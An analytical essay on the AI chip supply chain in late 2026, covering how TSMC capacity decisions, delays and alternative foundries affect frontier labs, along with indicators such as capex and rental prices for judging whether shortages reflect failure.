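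The threefold rate is too low for some labs. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Hardware may grow faster than spending because chips get cheaper for the same performance, but Anthropic has also paid high prices for short-term compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, so fourfold seems a reasonable rate for a leading lab.

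| Yearly hardware growth | Hardware shortfall after a six-month delay | Progress lost if algorithms improve 6-fold | If they don't improve | If they improve 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold (world total) | 1.6 times less | 2.1 months | 6 months | 1.2 months |
| 3-fold | 1.7 times less | 2.3 months | 6 months | 1.3 months |
| 4-fold (leading lab) | 2 times less | 2.6 months | 6 months | 1.6 months |

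The last two columns show how uncertain the result is. Ho and colleagues found a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year. They had only three suitable families of models, all from Meta's Llama series, and the results for these differed widely. They also assumed that algorithms improve at the same rate for small and large models, which they couldn't test. Kaplan's account supports the higher part of the range, since he concluded that algorithmic progress has contributed more than compute to the recent growth in capabilities.

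A loss of 2.6 months can matter because the leading labs are close together. In late 2025, the ten best models in Ho and colleagues' ranking were within about 0.2 points of each other, and the best score was rising by 0.55 points a year, so the whole group was within about four months of progress. A lab could lose several places if only its chips are late, but the order may not change much if every lab is delayed.

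### When research needs compute too

The calculation assumes that algorithms improve just as fast when chips are late. This is probably too optimistic, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that test their ideas. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Let s be the share of algorithmic progress that has to wait for the new chips. The formula becomes:

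progress lost = length of delay × (ln h + s × ln a) ÷ (ln h + ln a)

With fourfold hardware growth and sixfold algorithmic progress, a six-month chip delay sets a lab back 2.6 months if none of the algorithmic progress has to wait for the chips (s = 0). The lab loses 3.5 months if a quarter of that progress has to wait, and 4.3 months if half does. If all of it has to wait, the lab loses the full six months, because it carries out its original plan half a year later.

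Nobody has measured s well. Rao's minimum for model development should keep s low, because Anthropic would take compute from customers before it stopped many experiments. But s may be rising as AI does more of the research, because AI needs chips even for the thinking that human researchers can do while they wait for chips.

The loss also depends on whether later deliveries are late too. If one delivery is late but the next arrives on schedule, the lab soon has all the hardware it planned for. It loses only the discoveries it would have made in the meantime, and it may make some of these faster once it has the chips. The loss persists if every later delivery is also late, as would happen if TSMC opened a factory late.

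### Whether a delay is harmful

Investors and many people in the industry see late chips as a loss. Axios wrote in April 2026 that compute was "most likely to define who wins" the AI race, and reported that OpenAI had told investors its compute gave it an advantage over Anthropic. SemiAnalysis noted that Anthropic's annualized revenue grew by $6 billion in February 2026, and argued that it would have grown more with more compute. Thompson's criticism of TSMC is based on the same view.

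Other people want AI development to go more slowly so that safety research can keep up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs agree on limits to their models' abilities. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI. In response, Kaplan wrote that, given the uncertainties about alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building ever better versions of themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that Amodei has also called for a coordinated slowdown.

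None of them proposed doing this through a chip shortage, which would be a poor substitute. A lab short of chips can still use most of the ones it has to make its models more capable. If it follows a policy like Rao's, its customers will lose compute before its researchers do. Safety work also needs compute and could easily lose some of its small share.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposed changing how labs use their chips. In its example, which uses illustrative percentages, a lab cuts the share of its compute that improves capabilities from 66% to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. This would reduce the compute for capabilities research by a factor of 3.3. For a lab whose hardware grows fourfold a year, that is equivalent to delaying the research by about ten months, but its customers would get more compute. Outside auditors would check that the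 lab was using its compute as it said.

Kaplan's figures also imply that it is harder to slow AI by controlling chips. backslashN called them "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. If 10^26 operations are enough to train a leading model, a developer needs only about 16,000 accelerators, as in the earlier example, and could train one even during a shortage that delays a gigawatt cluster.

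A delay could make progress less steady. If a lab that was quadrupling its hardware every year received its chips six months late and all at once, its hardware would double within weeks, and its safety researchers would have less time to study each new model before the next one.

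## Contracts and second suppliers that could shorten the delay

Companies that want more chips can pay TSMC to build capacity sooner, pay another company to build it, or ask a government to help. These options differ mainly in who loses money if the new capacity sits idle and in how soon the first extra accelerator would run in a data center. Few of them would help before late 2029, because by December 2026 it was already too late to start a factory for a cluster due in January 2029.

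### Making a forecast believable

In *Contracting to Assure Supply* (2001), Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere studied a manufacturer that knows more about its demand than its supplier does. The manufacturer offers a forecast and a contract, the supplier builds capacity, and the manufacturer places its final order later, when it knows more. Extra capacity is useful to the manufacturer and costs it nothing, so it has a reason to exaggerate its forecast, and the supplier may distrust even an honest one. A manufacturer with strong demand can make its forecast credible by offering terms that one with weak demand couldn't afford.

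Suppose a chip designer asks a foundry for one more unit of capacity. The foundry earns 2 if the designer uses the unit and loses 3 if the unit stands idle. The designer earns 6 if it needs the unit. A "strong" designer has an 80% chance of needing it, and a "weak" one has a 20% chance.

| Expected profit from the extra unit | Strong designer | Weak designer |
|---|---|---|
| Designer, without a contract | 4.8 | 1.2 |
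| Foundry, without a contract | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Designer, if it owes 2 for an idle unit | 4.4 | −0.4 |
| Foundry, if the designer owes 2 for an idle unit | 1.4 | −0.4 |

Without a contract, both the strong and the weak designer ask for the unit. If the foundry thinks each is equally likely, it expects to lose 0.5 and doesn't build, even though it would profit from building for the strong designer. If the designer has to pay 2 for an idle unit, only the strong one will sign. The foundry then knows demand is probably real, and it loses only 1 if the unit stands idle. Any charge above 1.5 would deter the weak designer, while the strong one would still profit at a charge of 20.

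A prepayment works in a similar way if the foundry keeps it when the designer doesn't order.

Foundries have used such contracts before. In April 2021 UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes older kinds of chips, agreed to expand a factory for several customers, who paid deposits in return for long-term capacity at fixed prices. UMC planned to start production there about two years later.

The largest buyers could afford to guarantee a TSMC factory. TSMC has applied for tax breaks on a possible $22.6 billion factory in Brazos County, Texas, with about $14 billion for machines and $8.6 billion for buildings and other property (黃, 2026, *台積電德州設廠細節曝！擬斥資226億美元搶攻2奈米及更先進製程 減稅成關鍵*). If TSMC wrote off the machines over five years and the rest over 20, depreciation would total about $16 billion over the first five years. Nvidia's gross profit in a single quarter was more than five times that amount.

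The length of the guarantee is a bigger obstacle. A factory that opens in 2031 would need customers until at least 2036, and Nvidia would have to promise to buy wafers for chips it hasn't started to design. Companies have disclosed little about purchase commitments for years that distant. A shorter guarantee would leave TSMC with the risk in the later years, when a glut may be more likely.

A guarantee is also worth less if the buyers who give it could all run into financial trouble at the same time. Jim Fontanelli, an analyst at Arete Research, told Wei in July that TSMC's top five customers seemed to account for a larger share of its business than ever before. According to TSMC, Wei replied that this didn't concern him and that there were many new players in AI. But the new players mostly depend on the same AI boom, so a crash could leave several of them unable to pay.

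A contract can persuade TSMC to start construction sooner, but it can't make construction faster. If TSMC would otherwise wait a year for better evidence, a convincing guarantee saves a year. On the calendar given earlier, an agreement signed in December 2026 could lead to extra accelerators in spring 2029 if TSMC had an empty building ready, or in October 2029 at the earliest if it didn't. Both dates assume that TSMC can get the tools.

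### Paying for factories and machines

In the same exchange, Fontanelli noted that some of TSMC's customers were financing or investing in AI demand, and asked whether TSMC would do the same for companies further down the chain. Wei answered "so far, no", because TSMC's current way of working with customers was going smoothly. This is sensible for TSMC, because if it lent money to a lab and the lab failed, it would lose both the loan and the orders that depended on it. Such a loan also wouldn't produce any chips sooner, because the lab's demand already exceeds the supply.

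Buyers can also pay suppliers in advance. In 2005 Apple agreed to prepay five memory makers a total of $1.25 billion for flash memory through 2010. Nvidia has taken a similar approach, signing far larger contracts with memory makers and paying makers of substrates and other parts.

In 2012 the chipmakers Intel, TSMC and Samsung went further with the toolmaker ASML, agreeing to buy 23% of the company and contribute €1.38 billion to its research, partly to speed up the development of EUV machines. Chipmakers started using these machines for mass production only six or seven years later. Paying for more machines of an existing type should work much faster, but toolmakers still have to find more components and workers.

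The buyer takes most of the risk in these deals, including the risk that the supplier fails. In 2013 Apple agreed to advance $578 million to GT Advanced Technologies, which was to make sapphire for Apple in Arizona. GT couldn't make enough good sapphire and filed for bankruptcy a year later.

This kind of financing is most useful to a supplier that wants to expand but can't afford to. A small substrate maker may be in that position, but TSMC isn't. A buyer that paid for TSMC's machines would help mainly by bearing the loss if the machines stood idle, much as it would under a guarantee.

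### Would competition make TSMC build more?

Thompson argues in Stratechery that only competition will persuade TSMC to take more risk. At present, a customer that can't get enough wafers has to wait. If it could go to Samsung or Intel instead, TSMC would build more to avoid losing the business. The competitor would build factories too, and the industry would gain from both. Thompson argues that making Samsung or Intel a real alternative would cost the big technology companies much less than the revenue they stand to lose from a shortage.

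The earlier capacity example supports part of his argument. TSMC built 92 units when it expected demand of 100, partly because it could recover half of the sales it missed. If a competitor took all the missed sales, the loss on each missing wafer would rise from $33 to $66, and TSMC's best choice would be about 105 units. But a competitor would also take some of TSMC's regular business. If that cut expected demand to 90, TSMC would build about 95 units, hardly more than the original 92, so most of the extra capacity would have to come from the competitor.

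TSMC seems to respond to competition. In July, Gokul Hariharan, a JPMorgan analyst, asked whether it considered competitors when planning capacity. Wei replied that "every time when we think about business, we consider the competition". In October he added that TSMC didn't intend to leave business to others, 张 reported. These remarks fit Thompson's theory, although Wei gave rising demand as the main reason for TSMC's higher spending.

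Wei says switching foundries takes about five years and has "no shortcut". Thompson agrees that getting a chip working on a new process takes years. He also understands that designers stay with TSMC because the chip is a small part of a system's cost, so a cheaper foundry saves little, and a failed product could be a disaster.

Chip designers have used two foundries before. Apple had both Samsung and TSMC make the A9 processor for its 2015 iPhones, and in 2020 Nvidia used TSMC for its A100 data-center GPU and Samsung for most of its gaming GPUs. These examples show that a designer can use two foundries if it plans early, but not that it can move an existing accelerator to another foundry during a shortage.

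Wei's five-year timeline therefore makes relief in 2028 unlikely, but it gives customers little reason to put off starting with a second supplier. TSMC might also respond well before a competitor delivers its first chips. If a large customer began serious work with Samsung in 2027, TSMC could approve another factory that year to keep the customer's future business.

The shortage of tools is a more serious problem for Thompson's argument. While machines are scarce, TSMC may lose out on a machine that goes to Intel. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked Wei in July whether he worried about competitors taking those delivery slots. Wei talked about trust and technology in reply.

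Moving machines to a less experienced foundry could even reduce the supply of chips. Suppose 80% of TSMC's dies work but only 50% of the other foundry's do. A machine that makes the same number of dies at either company would then produce 37.5% fewer working dies at the other foundry. Until toolmakers can meet demand, a second foundry adds the most supply if it already has suitable machines that it isn't fully using.

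### Samsung and Intel

Samsung has at least one large AI customer for its newest technology. In July 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract through 2033 to make chips for Tesla at Samsung's factory in Taylor, Texas. That averages about $2 billion a year, or roughly 1% of TSMC's expected revenue for 2026.

Buyers' desire for a competing foundry isn't enough to create one, as Intel's position shows. In July 2025, Intel warned that it might pause or drop its next manufacturing technology, 14A, if it couldn't find a significant outside customer. Potential customers, however, would prefer to see the technology working before they commit. That September, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel and develop products with it, but the agreement didn't commit Nvidia to having Intel make its GPUs.

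Someone has to take the risk of an idle factory at Intel too. If Intel won't build without firm orders, its customers will have to sign much the same guarantees they could have offered TSMC, and also pay for a second chip design. In return, they would have more bargaining power with TSMC and some protection if TSMC's factories stopped.

Chan told Wei that several US companies were apparently talking to TSMC's competitors. A designer that began moving a product in December 2026 would finish in late 2029 at the earliest, but one that had already started could finish sooner.

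Buyers could get more accelerators if TSMC's other customers moved some of their chips to another foundry. Moving 5% of TSMC's N3 work would free about 96,000 to 105,000 wafers a year, enough for roughly 1.3 to 2.9 gigawatts of TPUs. Phone processors, CPUs and network chips are candidates. Their designers would face the cost and delay of switching, while AI companies would get most of the benefit, so the AI companies might have to pay them to switch.

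### Terafab

Musk's Terafab is the most ambitious attempt to create new capacity. SpaceX plans to build it in Grimes County, Texas, with a first phase costing more than $16.8 billion, according to *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk's Terafab* (Zhang, 2026). Intel joined in April 2026 and is expected to contribute its expertise in design, manufacturing and packaging. But SpaceX said in a securities filing that it and Tesla had agreed only on a general framework and still had to negotiate specific projects, timelines and spending.

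*Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) gives a target of 2027 for test chips and a 2028 timeline for the project, which looks very optimistic. In April, Wei told Musk that there were no shortcuts in building factories (Nenni, 2026, *TSMC to Elon Musk*). TechSoda reported that Wei also estimated that month that a factory takes two to three years to build and another two to three to reach full output. By that estimate, counting from August 2026, when Texas announced the project, full output would come between August 2030 and August 2032.

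TSMC's timetable for its own possible factory in Texas is even slower. Construction would start in 2027 and commercial operation in 2031, 黃 reported. Most of the spending on tools would come in 2030, according to *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026). TSMC may have chosen a slow schedule to delay ordering the expensive machines, but it already has the technology and the customers, while Terafab has no proven process and little experience.

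Terafab could move faster if TSMC ran it. Musk and TSMC disagreed in October about who would be in charge, but *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen* (Seyfferth, 2026) cites a report by the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes that Musk might let TSMC build and operate the factory after all. If Musk's companies paid for the building and machines, they would bear most of the loss from an idle factory. TSMC would get capacity without most of the risk that makes it cautious.

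TSMC would take a different risk. Musk wants to modify standard chipmaking machines and build new ones where existing machines hold up production, according to iNews24's *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기* (2026). People in the industry worry that a customer this closely involved could learn a manufacturer's methods and become a competitor. That would be a good reason for Wei to insist on running the factory, though he hasn't said it is his reason.

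Terafab's benefit to frontier labs is also uncertain. Musk wants its chips for cars, humanoid robots and AI data centers in space. Anthropic or OpenAI would gain only if the factory sold capacity to other companies, or if it led Musk's companies to order fewer wafers from TSMC. Terafab would also still need the same scarce chipmaking machines as other foundries.

### Packaging outside TSMC

Packaging capacity could grow sooner than wafer capacity. Intel's EMIB joins chips through small pieces of silicon embedded in the substrate, whereas CoWoS usually places the chips on a much larger connecting layer. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through those pieces, which improve the power supply to the chips and memory.

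After Wei welcomed EMIB-T on the July call, Haas Liu, an analyst at Bank of America, asked whether it might later help Intel win wafer business. Wei said that wafers and packaging were different businesses. Otherwise, he argued, ASE, a large packaging company, would also be a competitor in wafers. It is believable that Wei welcomes EMIB-T, because TSMC earns most of its money from wafers.

Wei was more doubtful about competitors' abilities in October, when he said he thought no other company could yet mass-produce packages at five times the reticle limit. An analyst asked whether TSMC would take over the work if a competitor failed to deliver. Wei didn't answer directly, but said getting customers' products to market was TSMC's first priority, according to 张.

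A designer might need a year or two to adapt its product to the new package and test it. The first extra accelerators could therefore arrive in 2028, or in late 2027 for a designer that started by mid-2026. Intel would bear the loss on unused packaging lines unless customers reserved them.

Outside packaging helps only as long as packaging is the bottleneck. EMIB-T also needs more complicated substrates, which could worsen another shortage.

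### Government support

The US government has mainly lowered the cost of building chip factories. Under the CHIPS Act, it had awarded 19 chip companies $30.7 billion, plus $5.5 billion in loans, for 40 projects by January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. Samsung's award for its Texas operations was $4.745 billion, according to NIST, the agency that runs the program.

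According to NIST, TSMC's Arizona subsidiary receives its grant as it meets construction, production and commercial milestones. The grant reduces what TSMC could lose on a factory, but it doesn't compensate TSMC if customers later stop ordering. A government could offer to cover part of that loss, but taxpayers would then be protecting some of the world's most profitable companies.

Subsidies can also affect where a company builds more than how much it builds. In its Texas application, TSMC says it is considering more land in Arizona as an alternative. It hasn't made a final decision. If the tax break only moves the factory from Arizona to Texas, it won't increase the world's supply of chips. The state comptroller supports the application, and the College Station school district will hold a hearing on December 10, according to KXXV's *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive*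 (2026). Terafab's county has already given it a full 35-year property tax exemption, despite opposition from most residents, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX secures 100% property tax exemption* (Uko, 2026).

Some public support also only offsets the higher cost of building in the US. TSMC expects its overseas factories to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next several years. That would be about $5.3 billion to $7.0 billion a year on its expected 2026 revenue.

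Governments could probably save more time by speeding up permits and power connections than by giving TSMC more money. These measures would help most at sites where construction, rather than the supply of machines, is delaying production.

### How much still depends on Taiwan

More TSMC factories in Arizona reduce the chip supply's dependence on Taiwan, but not on TSMC. TSMC's first Arizona factory is already producing chips, and the second is due to start in 2027 instead of 2028, the date in an earlier plan that NIST described. TSMC also plans to build factories there for N2 and newer nodes, as well as its own packaging plants.

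Packaging has been the main gap. Thompson noted in January 2026 that chips made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. This hardly delays a cluster in normal times, because flying wafers across the Pacific takes days. But in a war or blockade, the Arizona factories could keep making wafers while nobody could package them into accelerators.

Amkor may fill part of this gap. It began building a packaging plant in Arizona in October 2025 and expected to start production in early 2028. Accelerators packaged there would still need memory, much of it from South Korea, and substrates and other parts, many of them from Asia.

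Most of TSMC's new factories will still be in Taiwan. If a conflict stopped production on the island, TSMC's Arizona factories could replace only a small part of the lost output. A chip designer that used Samsung or Intel would be better protected, as long as its packaging didn't depend on Taiwan either.

Thompson doubts that companies will pay much to protect themselves against a war that may never happen. He thinks they are more likely to support a second foundry because TSMC's caution is already costing them revenue. He seems right about their incentives, but a company that chooses a second foundry only to get more chips may still send those chips to Taiwan for packaging.

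### The remedies compared

The dates are rough estimates of when the first extra accelerators could be running if the companies agreed in December 2026 and could get the tools and parts they needed.

| Remedy | Earliest effect | Who bears the loss if capacity is idle | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee or prepayment to TSMC | April to June 2029 with an empty building, otherwise October 2029 or later | The buyer, up to the amount it promised, then TSMC | Few buyers can promise orders for as long as a factory needs them |
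| Buyers pay for suppliers' expansion | 2027 to 2028 for parts, probably later for factory tools | Mostly the buyer | Money doesn't help a supplier that is short of components or workers |
| Samsung or Intel | Late 2029 to late 2031 for a product that starts now | The competitor, or customers that guarantee its orders | It needs the same scarce tools and a second chip design |
| Terafab | Late 2029 at best if TSMC runs it, probably later | Mostly Musk's companies | The partners haven't settled who will run it, and labs may get few of its chips |
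| Packaging at Intel or elsewhere | 2028, or late 2027 for designs already under way | The packaging company, or customers that reserve its lines | It doesn't help when wafers or memory are the bottleneck |
| Government support | 2031 for TSMC's possible Texas factory | Mostly the factory's owner, with taxpayers sharing the building cost | It may change where a factory is built without adding capacity |

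## How to tell whether the chain is working

Outsiders can't follow a lab's demand to the foundry, because the forecasts and most of the orders are private. But companies publish their spending, inventories and the opening dates of new facilities, and several firms track the price of renting an accelerator. Although any one of these figures can mislead, outsiders who compare them can often tell a real shortage from inflated orders, and can sometimes identify which link in the chain failed.

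### What counts as working

The chain fails when information or money that was available in time doesn't lead to capacity that buyers would have paid for. A shortage alone doesn't prove that this happened. If demand grew faster than anyone could have foreseen when work on the factories had to begin, every company may have acted sensibly.

"In time" means before the deadline for each step, which is two to three years ahead for a factory. "Would have paid for" means buyers would have covered the full cost of the extra capacity, including the risk of it standing idle. The capacity must also have been physically possible. If toolmakers had no machines to sell, the foundry didn't fail by not installing them, though the toolmakers may have failed earlier.

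Suppose customers want 150 units in 2028 and the industry can make only 100, but the best forecast anyone could have made at the end of 2025 would have justified building 120, at prices buyers would have accepted. Then 20 of the missing 50 units are a failure of the chain and the other 30 are bad luck. If the forecast had justified only 95, the chain would not have failed, even though customers would still be 50 units short.

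The chain can also fail by building too much, if companies had evidence that orders were inflated and built for them anyway.

### Eight indicators

| Indicator | Who publishes it | How far ahead it looks | Sign of success | Sign of failure | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry capex growth against earlier hyperscaler growth | TSMC and the cloud companies | 2 to 3 years | Foundry growth follows within a year | Foundry spending stays flat while hyperscalers' rises | Hyperscalers also buy land, buildings and power, and prices change |
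| Revisions to foundry capex guidance | TSMC, quarterly | 1 to 3 years | Guidance rises soon after demand does | Guidance stays flat while sales forecasts rise | Higher tool prices raise it without adding wafers |
| Toolmakers' backlogs | ASML and others | 1 to 3 years | Orders and planned output rise together | Orders shrink in a chip shortage, or exceed planned output | Chipmakers can inflate orders too, and ASML now reports its backlog only once a year |
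| Chip designers' inventories and commitments | Nvidia, Broadcom and others, quarterly | Months for inventories, 1 to 2 years for commitments | Commitments rise and inventories stay low relative to sales | Inventories rise faster than sales | Designers stock up before a new product, and most commitments may be for memory |
| Cloud companies' statements that demand exceeds supply | Cloud companies, on earnings calls | Up to a year | They report that shortages are easing | They report shortages for several years running | The claim costs nothing and pleases investors |
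| Accelerator rental prices | Silicon Data, Ornn and others | The present, or up to 2 years for long contracts | Rents are close to the cost of supply | Rents stay far above cost, or fall below it | Old chips lose value when newer ones arrive |
| Time from chip delivery to running cluster | Nobody, regularly | Months | A few months or less | Chips wait half a year or more | Companies publicize their fastest projects |
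| Promised against actual opening dates | TSMC, cloud companies, local authorities | 1 to 3 years | Sites open on time | Dates slip repeatedly | Companies can set easy dates, or call a site open when little of it runs |

The comparison of capex growth is the most forward-looking. The table below uses Alphabet and Meta because they report by calendar year, as TSMC does. The 2026 figures are the midpoints of company forecasts, and the forecasts for Alphabet and Meta date from the start of the year.

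| Year | Alphabet and Meta together | Change from previous year | Change in TSMC's capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $60 billion | −5% | −16% |
| 2024 | $92 billion | +52% | −2% |
| 2025 | $164 billion | +79% | +37% |
| 2026 | $305 billion | +86% | +52% |

Since 2024, TSMC's spending has moved in the same direction as the two companies' spending a year earlier, but by less: −2% after −5%, +37% after +52%, and +52% after +79%. In the last two years it grew about two-thirds as fast as theirs had the year before. If that continued, TSMC's budget would grow by nearly 60% in 2027, to about $98 billion, more than any of the analysts' forecasts given earlier. Three years are too few to establish a rule, and a shortage of tools could hold spending down. But a 2027 budget near the analysts' average of $75 billion would mean that TSMC was responding much less than before, or couldn't get the tools.

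### Accelerator rental prices

The rent for an accelerator, usually quoted per GPU per hour, is the most direct evidence of what buyers will pay. Comparing the rent with the cost of supplying one more accelerator shows whether more capacity would have been worth building.

Suppose a new GPU costs $100,000, including its share of the rack, network and building. If the owner writes it off over five years and rents it out 80% of the time, that cost is spread over about 35,000 hours, or $2.85 per rented hour. Interest at 10% on the average balance adds about $0.70, and 2 kilowatts of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $0.20. The total is just under $4 an hour, before staff and repairs.

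In late November 2026, SpaceXAI cut its rent for smaller clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the rental market. The new rent is still at least two and a half times the estimated cost. It is also about what large customers such as Anthropic and Google already pay SpaceXAI, so the high price isn't limited to a few desperate buyers.

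Rental indexes often disagree. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price, based on only 36 listings, was $3.53, or 29% higher. Six weeks later, Parekh gave a market rate of $6.53 for the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory. Better memory would raise the price, but a rate 2.4 times the $2.74 index probably also means that the two sources count different kinds of rental. Following one index over time is therefore safer than comparing levels across indexes.

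Prices for longer contracts give some information about what renters expect. Between May and November 2026, spot rents for Nvidia's B200 (a Blackwell GPU) rose by 28%, while prices rose by 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts, according to Silicon Data figures in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. If all three prices were 100 in May, the one-year price would be 122 in November and the two-year price 114, which implies a price of 106 for the second year. Renters seemed to expect much of the increase to disappear by late 2027. They may have expected the shortage to ease, or just newer chips to make the B200 less attractive.

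Futures could eventually provide a clearer signal. CME, the Chicago derivatives exchange, planned to list futures on rental prices for H100 and B200 chips from October 5, according to *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026). TSMC would learn little about 2029 from even an active market in these contracts, because both chips will be several generations old by then.

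### Combining the indicators

Rents and inventories are most useful when read together.

| Rents | Inventories and order books | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low inventories | A real shortage | Whether buyers pay extra for immediate use |
| High | Rising inventories, long order books | Chips are waiting for buildings or power | Data center opening dates |
| Falling | Rising inventories, long order books | Buyers inflated their orders | Cancellations, and renters trying to pass on capacity |
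| Falling | Low inventories, rising shipments | Supply is catching up, or newer chips are replacing old ones | Rents for the newest chips alone |

Some indicators are much better evidence than others, so counting how many point each way would be misleading. Suppose a real shortage and an inflated one seem equally likely at first. Cloud companies might report excess demand in 90% of real shortages and 60% of inflated ones, since the claim is easy to make. Such a report should raise the estimated chance of a real shortage only from 50% to 60%. High rents with low inventories might occur in 70% of real shortages but only 10% of inflated ones, so also seeing them would raise the estimate to about 91%. These percentages are guesses, and the calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. The same complaint from a second cloud company would add less than the first, because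 both companies have the same reasons to make it.

The indicators also describe different years. Rents in December 2026 depend on factories that TSMC approved in 2024 or earlier, while TSMC's capex in 2026 mostly affects supply in 2028 and 2029. So when rents are high and capex is growing rapidly, the chain may have failed two years earlier and now be recovering.

### Would they have warned of the 2026 shortage?

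The table applies the same indicators to 2023 and 2024, using only what was public by the end of each year.

| Indicator | By December 2023 | By December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet and Meta's capex against TSMC's | Theirs roughly flat, TSMC's falling | Theirs up by about half, TSMC's roughly flat |
| TSMC's capex guidance | Lowered during the year from $32–36 billion to about $32 billion | Narrowed from $28–32 billion to slightly above $30 billion |
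| ASML's orders | Weak for most of the year | Weak, and ASML cut its sales forecast for 2025 |
| Nvidia's supplies | Inventories low, commitments rising | Commitments up to about $29 billion |
| Cloud companies' statements | GPUs scarce | Microsoft and Amazon both short of capacity |
| H100 rents | Up to about $8 an hour | Roughly $2 to $2.50 an hour |
| Time to running cluster | No regular data | One famous case: xAI's first cluster, in 122 days |
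| Opening dates | First Arizona factory delayed from 2024 to 2025 | Second Arizona factory delayed from 2026 to 2027 or 2028 |

At the end of 2023, the indicators showed a severe shortage of accelerators. Nvidia's inventory was about $5 billion, the same as a year earlier, although its quarterly revenue had more than tripled. But all the evidence was of a current shortage, and the bottleneck was packaging. Nothing in the hyperscalers' budgets yet suggested that TSMC's wafers would run short in 2026, so someone using these indicators would not have predicted it.

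The warning came in spring 2024. In April, Alphabet reported quarterly capex of $12 billion, nearly double the figure a year earlier, and said it expected to spend about that much or more in each remaining quarter. Meta raised its capex forecast that month, and Microsoft said demand for AI was a bit higher than its capacity. In July, TSMC raised only the bottom of its capex range. The large buyers were rapidly increasing their spending, while TSMC had cut its own in 2023 and planned to keep it roughly flat in 2024.

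The delay in Arizona was evidence of the same thing. In December 2022, TSMC planned to start making N3 wafers at its second factory there in 2026. It said the two Arizona factories would together make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or 50,000 a month. It had earlier planned 20,000 a month for the first, which left about 30,000 for the second, or 17% to 19% of TSMC's actual N3 capacity in the second quarter of 2026. The second factory would have made far fewer wafers than that in its first year, but in January 2024 anyone could see that its N3 capacity would arrive at least a year late.

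Rents pointed in the opposite direction. The H100's rent fell by about three-quarters from its peak, and by autumn 2024 some people in the industry were describing a burst GPU bubble. In the earlier table of combinations, falling rents with rising shipments suggest that supply is catching up. That was true of the H100 in 2024, but its rents were no guide to the supply of N3 wafers in 2026. TSMC's outlook was also too optimistic. In July 2024, Wei expected supply to stay very tight through 2025 and hoped it would ease in 2026.

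The warning still came early enough to be somewhat useful. Going from a finished building to production takes 18 to 20 months, so if TSMC had started installing tools in July 2024, production could have begun between January and March 2026. A new factory approved that month would have opened between mid-2026 and mid-2027. ASML cut its forecast in October 2024, so toolmakers probably had machines to sell.

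By the definition above, part of the 2026 shortage was a failure, and the chip designers share responsibility for it with TSMC. In October 2024, Nvidia's supply commitments were about $29 billion, or roughly 0.8 quarters of its revenue. In November 2026 they were 3.4 quarters. Much of the increase is for memory, but Nvidia had clearly backed its forecasts with less money in 2024.

Indicators picked after a shortage can be made to fit it, so it helps to test them on a glut too. In 2021, TSMC's capex grew by 75% while Alphabet and Meta's grew by about 15%, which would have correctly warned of too much capacity. This was partly luck, because those two companies mattered much less to TSMC then. By July 2022, Nvidia's inventory had risen by 84% in a year while its revenue had grown by only 3%. That correctly indicated a glut, but too late to stop TSMC from spending the money.

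### The indicators in December 2026

| Indicator | Latest value | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry capex growth against earlier hyperscaler growth | +52% in 2026, after +79% for Alphabet and Meta in 2025 | The foundry is responding, but not fully |
| Capex guidance | Raised in July, unchanged in October | Probably limited by tools |
| Toolmakers' backlogs | ASML expects demand above its planned supply in 2027 and 2028 | Orders arrived, but late |
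| Inventories and commitments | Nvidia's commitments up 40% in a quarter, TSMC's inventory down from 87 to 82 days | A real shortage of new chips |
| Cloud companies' statements | Microsoft reported in October that some rented GPU capacity was late | Weak evidence of a shortage |
| Rental prices | B200 up 28% since May, but below its peak | High, with signs of easing |
| Time to running cluster | No regular data | Unknown |
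| Opening dates | Second Arizona factory slightly ahead of its latest schedule, many data centers late | Factories improving, buildings doubtful |

TSMC left its capex unchanged in October while raising its sales forecast, Focus Taiwan reported. The tool shortage is a likelier reason than a loss of confidence, since TSMC also said that future capex would be much higher. It spent $13.8 billion in the third quarter, according to 张, less than a quarter of the bottom of its $60–64 billion range for the full year. If TSMC misses that range, late machines will be the first explanation to consider.

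Nvidia's commitments grew about twice as fast as its revenue, which rose roughly 20% that quarter. This gap would be a bad sign if unsold chips were piling up at the foundry, but TSMC's inventory is falling relative to its costs because it is shipping more wafers.

#### TSMC's outlook for 2027

On October 15, TSMC said it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 because customer demand kept growing, 박 reported. TSMC also told analysts that its total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, and that most of the coming increase would be at the leading edge.

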